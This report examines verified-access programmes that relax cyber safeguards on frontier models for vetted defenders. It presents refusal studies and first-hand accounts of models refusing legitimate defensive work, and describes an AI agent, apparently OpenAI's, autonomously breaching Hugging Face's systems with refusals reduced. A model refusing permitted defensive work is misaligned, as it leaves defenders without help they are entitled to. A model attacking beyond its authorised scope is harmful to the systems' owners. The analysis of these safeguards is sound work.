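# Verified access to frontier AI models for cyber defenders: checking identity and authority, and limiting what a compromised account can reach

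## Why defenders need a separate way in

Under verified access, an AI company lifts some of its restrictions on cybersecurity work for people and organisations it has checked. The restrictions exist because much of this work involves dual-use requests, whose answers would help attackers as well as defenders. For example, both could use an explanation of how an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) works. Companies that offer frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, therefore put safeguards on such requests, and by default these apply to every customer. During 2026, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each opened a separate path for defenders. In July of that year, the people who investigate and contain security breaches at Hugging Face ran into the safeguards while working on an intrusion.

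### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers publish and download. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that a malicious dataset let an intruder run code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps, ran the entire campaign, and Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI answered that question on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, said that its own models had driven the intrusion during an internal test of cyber capabilities.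 They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test.

Hugging Face followed with a technical post-mortem on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and a replay of the intrusion reconstructed from its logs. The replay starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and covers 17,613 actions. The intrusion ended at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the post-mortem as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Activity varied widely from day to day, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from the company's account. The agent began in a third party's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and spent only about two and a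 half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

A log of that size is slow to read by hand, so the responders wanted to use a model. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, which let software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The requests included large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads (the code an exploit delivers) and traces of command and control (the channel an attacker uses to steer compromised machines), and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own hardware. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours, where such work would usually take days. The disclosure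 does not name the hosted models the responders tried.

One company's account, written by people who had just been through an attack, is weak evidence of a general problem. At least one other first-hand report appeared the same summer and, unlike the first, names the models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter on the site of the training company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the writer's team, including one for a security scan of the software project OpenWorker. So the problem does not seem to be limited to live malware during an incident.

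### Why the text of a request does not settle it

Hugging Face's explanation was that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The problem is mainly missing information rather than careless engineering. A responder who pastes an intruder's command into a model and asks what it does sends the same words as a novice criminal who has bought the command and wants to know how to use it. Whether the answer does harm depends on who is asking, whose machines the command will affect and what happens next, and none of these facts is in the text.

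The difficulty has a simple form in probability. After reading a request, the odds that the sender is an attacker are

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how often attackers send such text ÷ how often defenders do).

If both groups send the text equally often, the ratio is 1, and the provider learns nothing about which group the sender belongs to. A better classifier helps only where the two groups write differently. A raw attack log looks nearly the same from either group, because the attacker wrote most of it. For such text, the provider can either apply one rule to everybody or look for evidence outside the text.

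Hugging Face's staff had a similar problem when they examined the evidence. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because its responders could not tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence). Lee co-wrote another post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it accordingly. Skilled people with the files in front of them could not tell what the code was for, and a provider sees much less than they did.

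An applicant can add a sentence saying that the work is defensive, but an attacker can easily do the same, so the sentence is very weak evidence of intent. Models may even have learned to discount it.

### Two kinds of safeguard

"Safeguards" covers two mechanisms. The first is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. This behavior is part of the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs and whoever is asking. The second is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and can block them, flag them or send them elsewhere.

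OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes two safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated monitors also look for signs of suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. A user whose traffic is rerouted may therefore get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

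A provider can turn a classifier off, or make it more lenient, for one account and leave it on for the rest. It cannot adjust trained refusals in the same way, because all customers share the model's weights. To relax them for some users, it generally has to train another model and restrict access to it. OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, reduces classifier-based refusals but still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and the unauthorised exploitation of other people's systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. OpenAI has also trained more permissive variants of its models and restricted them to users it has checked more thoroughly. A defender whose account has only the relaxed classifier may still be refused by the model itself.

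It is unclear whether a classifier or the model itself stopped the responders at Hugging Face. The company wrote that the providers' guardrails "blocked" its requests, which sounds like a classifier, while Lee wrote that the models refused. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, complained to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, about tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads and tools that get your account flagged. A count of refusals would miss the harm that flagging can do. If the provider suspends a responder's account during an incident, the responder loses the harmless uses of the model too.

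### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, measures how often AI models refuse to help defenders. It uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students wrote them while under attack, which makes the prompts more realistic than those in most test sets. Each prompt was a single question with a single answer, and the answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A pattern-matching program identified refusals, which included flat denials, denials with an explanation or a deflection, and answers too generic to act on.

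By this count the models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means configuring a machine to offer fewer openings, and for malware analysis (34.3%). The rate was 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response.

The figure for log analysis was zero, which is surprising given the Hugging Face case. This is probably because of how the program sorted prompts. It put each prompt in the first category whose keywords matched, and log analysis came last, so a prompt about a log that also mentioned malware, an exploit or an incident went into another category. The prompts left in log analysis had little attack content, so the zero is little evidence of what happens when a responder pastes in thousands of lines of an intruder's commands.

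Campbell and colleagues also asked whether it helps users to say they are authorised. They searched the prompts for phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), "authorized" or the name of the competition, and for a short list of attack terms such as "exploit" and "payload".

| Prompts | Refused | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% without it |
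| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% without one |
| With both | 50.0% | 28.7% with attack vocabulary only |
| Statement of authorisation edited out | 13.7% | 21.8% as first written |

The models refused more often when prompts stated authorisation. The last row is the most useful because its tasks are the same and the researchers removed only the claim. The other rows compare different prompts, and students who mention their authority may be asking for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations: a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that people who try to trick them often claim to be security researchers.

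The direction of the effect seems believable, but the sizes seem less so. The published percentages imply that little more than a hundred of the 2,390 prompts carried a statement of authorisation, and that the 50% figure is based on about ten prompts. The rewording test started from prompts that the models had refused, and Campbell and colleagues report no control in which they sent the same prompts again unchanged. Since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try, some of the drop might have appeared anyway. The refusal counter also overcounted, flagging 50% of a sample of 200 answers as refusals where human judges found 35%, so the researchers call their rates upper bounds. That sample must have held a much higher share of refusals than the full set, so the same error can't be applied directly to the 12.2% figure.

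The researchers may also be counting some reasonable refusals as wrongful, because they treat every prompt from the sanctioned competition as legitimate. One of their examples asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, and refusing that is not obviously a mistake. They also did not show that refusals hurt anyone's defence. Their methods mention a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they report no result for it.

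The largest caveat is that all three models date from 2024, several generations before the ones that Hugging Face's responders would have tried, so 12.2% may not reflect the current rate. The reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but they don't show whether it has grown or shrunk.

Rephrasing requests would probably not help defenders much. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals. A predictor that used only the attack vocabulary and the statements of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a prompt's overall meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to react to how close a request comes to harmful material in general, so a list of words to avoid would be of little use to a malware analyst, whose work is about harmful material.

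### Lifting the safeguards for everyone, or for some

People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as Forlini reports. Delangue argued for open models, which let a responder work "without asking anyone's permission". He has a commercial interest in open models, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Attackers can use a model that has no restrictions, or remove the restrictions from an open one, so refusals mainly hinder people who follow the rules.

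Sacks's argument has some force for the particular task, since a refusal by a hosted model protects nobody if a freely available one will explain a captured payload. It is much weaker as a case for lifting safeguards altogether. The intruder in the same incident was a set of OpenAI's strongest models with their cyber refusals turned down, and they broke into a well-known company's production systems without a human directing them. A provider that dropped all its safeguards would be offering roughly that capability to any paying customer. Governments were also restricting access. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a way around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

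A local model is a real alternative. It kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's own environment, an advantage no hosted service can fully match. But it requires hardware and people who have tested the model beforehand. Unlike Hugging Face, most organisations that suffer a breach are not in the business of running AI models. A hosted model may be the only capable one available to them, and verified access is an attempt to let them use it without opening it to everyone.

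Republic World's *AI vs AI* carries an objection from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. He said that defenders under attack need near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes, and that pointing them to a vetted application programme does not provide this. A programme could in principle be fast enough if it checked people before they needed access or checked them very quickly, though existing programmes may or may not do so. But Wolf is right that access granted after the incident was over would not have helped his colleagues.

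### What a provider has to establish

Suppose ransomware hits a hospital on a Saturday night, encrypting files so that the attackers can demand payment for their release. The hospital's responder has a sample of the malware and the logs of the affected servers. She wants a frontier model to explain how the malware spreads so that she can decide which wards to disconnect. Almost all her questions are dual-use, meaning that the answers could also help an attacker. Before answering, the provider needs to know several things about her, which are easy to confuse with one another.

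Identity proofing is a one-time check that an applicant is the real person or organisation they claim to be. In OpenAI's programme, an individual could prove their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). For the hospital, the check would also need to show that the hospital exists and that the responder works there. Even a perfect check would not establish what she is allowed to do or who will be using her account next month.

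Authentication checks, at each sign-in or request, that the user is the one the provider approved. If the ransomware gang has stolen the responder's password and the provider requires nothing else, the gang can sign in as her and get all the access she was granted after proving her identity. An intruder inside a hospital's network is well placed to do this, which makes a defender's account a more attractive target than an ordinary one.

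Authority is permission from the owner of a system to test it, or to analyse it and its data. The hospital can give its responder authority over its own file servers, but may not be able to do so for the scanner that a manufacturer maintains remotely or the patient records that another company hosts. Even when she has proved her identity and signed in properly, she may have no right to probe the hosting company's machines to check whether the malware got in through them. A statement in a prompt is also weakest as evidence of authority, because "I am authorised" is a claim about an agreement between two other parties that the model cannot look up.

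A grant is approved access that the provider attaches to a particular account, role, workspace or project. That choice affects the reach of a compromised account, meaning everything an intruder could use, read or change after taking it over. If the provider attaches the hospital's grant to its whole workspace, the billing clerk has the same relaxed safeguards as the responder, and so does anyone who takes over the clerk's account. If the provider limits the grant to the responder's account and one project for this incident, an intruder has fewer ways to get it, and the end of the incident is an obvious time to revoke it.

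Each of these can fail while the others hold, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A passport check, for example, does not stop someone from using a stolen session. All of them rely on evidence from outside the conversation, and a grant based on that evidence can change the safeguards at the account level. The responder therefore does not have to persuade the model of anything, and evidence from Campbell and colleagues suggests she would be unwise to try.

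### The programmes so far

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched its programme on 5 February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In early April, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a frontier model with controlled deployment through Project Glasswing. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) puts this about a week before 14 April, when OpenAI added further access tiers, which determine the models and dual-use work available to an approved user. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained for security work, for the highest tier, and planned to expand the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a successor model on 7 May. By the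 time of the Hugging Face breach, the programme was called Daybreak, and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* discussed the responders' difficulty alongside Daybreak and Glasswing. Anthropic verifies defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, and tiered versions followed in August and October 2026.

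## Deciding what each tier unlocks and who may apply

A provider that gives defenders special access has to decide how much to unlock for each of them. Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026, which is simple to run but hard to set well. If that level includes exploit development, the provider must either vet a hospital's incident responder as strictly as a penetration-testing firm or give attack tools to people it has barely vetted. If it excludes exploit development, professional penetration testers keep getting refusals. Tiers let a provider match the checks to the danger of the work, but someone has to separate kinds of work that overlap during a real incident.

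OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers on 10 August: Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. On 6 October, Anthropic moved to three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Both companies have revised the details since.

### What each tier allows

Anthropic's rules below come from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of 2 December 2026, and OpenAI's come from its Daybreak help page as of 30 November. Penetration testers try to break into agreed systems to find weaknesses. Red teams do the same more broadly and imitate a real intruder.

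| Tier | Permitted work | Models with relaxed safeguards | Who may apply | Approved users | Still prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent |
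| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, development of offensive tools and exploits | Same as Defense Access | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Same as Defense Access |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques | Same as Defense Access | Organisations only | Up to 25 | Same as Defense Access |
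| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, secure code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, patch validation | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | No number given | Compromising systems with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond it |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Blue's models, plus GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Organisations only | No number given | Same as Daybreak Blue |

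Anthropic gives every tier the same models but relaxes their safeguards to different degrees. A responder with Defense Access therefore uses the same models as a red team, but she is allowed to analyze malware and not to develop exploits. The safeguards have to distinguish these uses from the text of her requests alone. Anthropic warns approved users that permitted work may still be refused or blocked.

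OpenAI also varies which models each tier can use. It keeps the models it has trained for offensive work out of Blue, and a user who cannot select GPT-5.6-Cyber cannot prompt it into answering requests it should refuse. This is easier to enforce but coarser, because a responder who needs even one answer available only from a Red model has to get her organisation into Red.

Anthropic does not explain why it set the caps at 75 and 25 seats. A cap makes sense, even if the exact numbers are arbitrary, because it limits how many accounts an intruder could usefully steal. In Claude Console, where customers manage their use of the API, every organisation administrator counts as a seat. If an organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit, so an administrator who adds one tester too many during an emergency could cut off the whole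 team. Only people on the team named in the application may hold seats in the two upper tiers. On Anthropic's Team plan, by contrast, every user gets Defense Access automatically, whether or not they do security work.

The two companies also word their prohibitions differently. Most of the items on Anthropic's list are outcomes, such as extortion or physical damage, that no customer could authorise for a legitimate test. OpenAI's current prohibitions depend on intent and permission. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the original programme post, ruled out "malware creation or deployment" and data exfiltration (copying data out of a system) even for trusted users. A red team can hardly work under that rule, because its testers routinely write code that behaves like malware and show that data could be copied out. A rule based on permission suits their work better, but it makes proof of authority more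 important, since whether an exploit is acceptable depends on whether the target's owner has authorised the test.

### OpenAI's test of advanced requests

OpenAI's August post also included figures on how much difference its tiers make in practice. OpenAI built a test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, that measures how often each model responds to the kinds of requests attackers and red teams make. These requests involve exploit chains (several flaws used one after another), login bypasses, privilege escalation (turning limited control of a machine into full control) and other advanced scenarios.

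GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and released to Red customers alongside the post, completed 95.0%.

Blue removed the classifiers that screen Sol's traffic, so half a percentage point looks like a strangely small gain. It makes sense once the rate is split into its two parts:

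completion rate = share of requests the classifiers let through × share of those that the model answers.

Blue stops the classifiers from blocking requests, so the result depends only on the model's own willingness, which was 2.0% for these requests. The model would have refused nearly all of them no matter how many the classifiers had been stopping. OpenAI says in the post that without the classifiers, Sol still declines highly dual-use work such as penetration testing of live systems. OpenAI had to train a different model to get above 2.0%.

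One sample request asked for a complete tool that would get past a Mac's built-in password store and decrypt browser cookies. A tester could use such a tool to show a client what an intruder on an employee's laptop would get, but a thief could also use it on someone else's laptop. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while Sol refused it with and without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, and reported the results on the day it launched a product. The post does not give the number of requests or the rule for deciding that a model had completed one. If there were only a few hundred requests, the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% would be one or two requests, which might be chance. The difference between those scores and 95.0% is much too large to be chance, but one would expect it from a model that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests of this type. OpenAI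 describes the test as a measure of how often a model will respond, so it does not show whether the answers were any good.

OpenAI's other results suggest that the specialised model is more willing than Sol but only sometimes more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits, and at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, apparently because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI let both models take twice as many steps. (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* claims that the new model won at every task, which does not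 match OpenAI's post.) A defender who mainly needs clear reports on flaws in her own code may do better with Sol, the lower-tier model.

The 2.0% figure covers offensive requests, which are the kind Red is for. Blue is for work such as malware analysis and incident response. The post gives no completion rate for that work, with or without Blue, though this is the number responders would most want to see. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* says that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI's test shows that Blue barely reduces refusals of offensive requests, but it doesn't show how much Blue reduces refusals of defensive ones.

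### A further gate inside Red

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, effectively adds another access level. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that it went first to a limited number of Red customers. An organisation in Red gets GPT-5.6-Cyber automatically but needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI officials told reporters that the model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. They said OpenAI had reported all of them and that the owners had patched them. The kernel work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That comes to less than $1,300 per flaw,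 although TechCrunch called the 948 "potential issues", a weaker claim than working exploits. Even if only a fraction were exploitable, many criminal groups could pay this price, which largely explains why OpenAI does not want to give the model to every Red customer at once.

The restriction is also meant to guard against the model itself, because a model that will attack almost anything on request is dangerous even when its user is honest if it goes beyond the systems the user has named. OpenAI trained its model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber* advertises that the model stays "within the scope that researchers set".

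### Incident response and the newest models

In August OpenAI described Blue as access to its frontier general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and listed incident response among its uses. On 30 November it still listed incident response under Blue, but Blue no longer relaxed the safeguards on the company's newest models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Blue makes little difference to how GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra respond.

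As a partial exception, a responder with only Blue can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models if her workspace is approved for Red. She needs Red herself for the GPT-6.2 models. An independent responder cannot use the exception because individuals cannot apply for Red. A hospital could apply, but the tier's stated purpose is advanced security assessment and vulnerability research, and the hospital only wants to read its own logs with the best available model.

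OpenAI gives no reason for the split on its help page, but the most likely one is capability. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. The company may want the tier that admits the most people to be the last to get relaxed safeguards on such models. If so, Blue will probably stay about a generation behind the frontier.

How much this hurts a responder depends on the task. Hugging Face's staff got through 17,000 actions with GLM-5.2, a free model that CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes as nearly rivalling the American companies' products. A responder with Blue and GPT-6 Sol is probably at least as well equipped as they were, provided the model answers. Standard safeguards also allow some security work. OpenAI lists threat modelling, secure code review, patching and general defensive work as uses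 that need no approval, and the broadly released version of Astra performs defensive tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The responder will have trouble when she pastes in raw material from an attack, such as a captured payload, and asks about it. For that, she would do well to choose an older model.

She would also have to know this in advance. After Blue is approved, an administrator still has to enable it, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user then has to turn on a toggle that is off by default. Someone who selects the newest model, as most people would, and sees a refusal could easily conclude that her approval has failed.

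Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine in August that Blue "fixes the gap" that had left Hugging Face's responders without a frontier model. This was a fair description of Blue's purpose while it included OpenAI's best general model, but by the end of November it applied only to the older models. The stated terms of Anthropic's Defense Access are more generous, covering incident response on every Mythos, Opus and Sonnet model from the October releases onwards. Anthropic has not published a completion rate that would show how well this works in practice.

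### Access through another company's product

A defender can also benefit from a restricted model without prompting it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. A customer of such a product starts a defined task and receives a defined result.

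OpenAI is doing something similar. Its partners announced more than 35 products and services in September, and Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may build its models into what they sell. Using one of these products is probably more realistic for a small water utility with no security staff than having its own account, since someone else runs the model and reads the output.

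It suits incident response less well. A responder's questions change with every answer, and a product that can only return patches cannot help her decide which wards to disconnect. She could hire an outside firm whose staff use the model for her, but Anthropic requires the firm to have separate approval for client work in addition to its tier. This approval is usually for a "managed service", in which the client sees only finished deliverables that the firm's staff have reviewed. In December, Anthropic was still not accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI allows approved users to work on systems they do not own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, but they may not pass their access on to clients. It directs firms with customer-facing services to a separate partner programme.

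Google and Microsoft take part as sellers of Claude, each through its own cloud. As of 2 December 2026, customers of both could apply for all three of Anthropic's tiers:

- On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the customer links a project to Anthropic's verification portal before applying. After approval it turns on the tier, accepts a safety addendum and switches on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses.
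- On Microsoft Foundry, the customer deploys a Claude model, links its subscription to the same portal, applies, and turns on the tier once it has approval.

In both cases Anthropic decides who gets access, so a defender it has rejected cannot get access through Google or Microsoft instead. These terms apply only to Claude and are separate from any limits the two companies put on their own security models.

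### Grounds for exclusion

Anthropic was unusually open about its reasons for turning organisations away when it launched the three tiers. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave five grounds:

- **Work.** The programme is for defence, and an organisation whose main business lies elsewhere may not qualify.
- **Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
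- **Environment.** The company considers the laws an organisation operates under, the risk that somebody diverts the capabilities, and the risk that somebody compels the organisation to give access.
- **Customers.** Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or repurposed.
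- **Tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access.

Honest applicants can do least about the ground for refusal that concerns their environment. Anthropic may refuse a security company with an impeccable record because the government it operates under could order it to hand over its account. The concern is surely justified in some places, but it may exclude defenders who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic named no countries, so a company in this position must apply to find out whether it will be accepted.

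Government red teams may apply for Red Team Access, so the caution about military and police customers is not a ban. OpenAI seems more relaxed about such customers. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, counts defence and law enforcement organisations among the 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The two companies might therefore treat a contractor that mostly works for an intelligence service quite differently.

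Anthropic had removed the list of grounds from its help page by 2 December, though it may well still apply them. In the remaining notice, Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI's help page has no comparable list and names no barred countries or types of organisation. It says approval depends on factors such as identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. "Risk considerations" is broad enough for OpenAI to reject an applicant from a high-risk country or a state-linked company, though the page doesn't rule out either in advance. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

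### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The tier is for teams that carry out authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. An applicant must show that it has permission to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access.

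Anthropic was working with the US government to expand Project Glasswing in August, before the Specialized Access tier existed. Glasswing's members moved into the tier in October and did not need new approval for current models. Anthropic said then that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic does not say which agency takes part, what it reviews or whether it can veto an applicant. Involving a government is reasonable, because it may know that a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service when no public register shows this, and it has a legitimate interest in who is learning to attack its power grid. But a European grid operator that wants the tier would have to let a foreign government review its plans for testing its own network. Some operators would refuse, and their own governments might forbid them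 to agree.

### Who should decide

When OpenAI added tiers to its programme on 14 April, the company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate the decisions over time. OpenAI made "democratizing cyber defense" the first pillar of its cybersecurity action plan. In the plan, OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, and rejects both unrestricted release and a system that serves only a few chosen organisations.

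Objective criteria are attractive because they do not depend on reputation. A rural hospital's security lead who is unknown to OpenAI can pass the same check as a researcher at a famous firm. Automating the checks also makes it practical to admit thousands of members. If a human had to weigh every case, the programme would either be slow or admit mostly people the reviewers already knew.

The main weakness is that the criteria easiest to make objective are about identity, which is a poor guide to what someone will do. A criminal can have a valid passport, and a patient attacker can take a few months to meet a published list of requirements. An automated check also wouldn't easily capture the risk that a government will compel an honest company to share its access, because assessing that risk takes judgement about law and politics.

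Anthropic selected a small group to receive Mythos first, partly so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. This seems reasonable for a model that can find hundreds of flaws in an operating system, because a few well-placed organisations can patch software that everybody uses, while wrongly admitting a single user could do a lot of harm. The argument weakens as other models catch up, and selection helps defenders less if nobody in the group maintains their software.

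In practice the two companies are closer than their arguments suggest. Anthropic's lowest tier is open to any individual on a paid plan who passes the checks, and it has no default limit on users. OpenAI uses a good deal of discretion at the top. In August it said that Blue and Red were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November individuals could not apply for Red, although some "may have access as an exception". Such exceptions are far from objective criteria, since nobody can apply for them. Judging an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem is also a matter of opinion, and probably favours large firms.

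Critics object to giving only selected defenders access. Delangue of Hugging Face wrote in July that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need more powerful models, CNA reports. In the same article, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, argues that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Some security researchers similarly complained in November that Blue's limits leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to the TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July saying that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.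 The letter opposed a ban on open-weight models, though, so signing it was not a call to drop the checks on closed ones.

The strength of the critics' point depends on how far open models lag behind. A restriction protects little and mostly annoys honest users if the gap is small, but if the gap is large, as the results for GPT-6 Cyber suggest it may be for finding new flaws in bulk, it denies attackers a capability they could not easily get elsewhere. This suggests relaxing safeguards quickly for work that open models already do well, including much of incident response, and slowly for the rest. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, suggested something similar when he told CNA that the companies should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation".

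Both companies let small organisations into the lower tier. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over about six months, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. This funding does little to help small organisations enter the upper tiers, because large firms can more easily meet the paperwork and security conditions. However, Anthropic has a separate route into Red Team Access for small testing firms that lack the usual accreditations.

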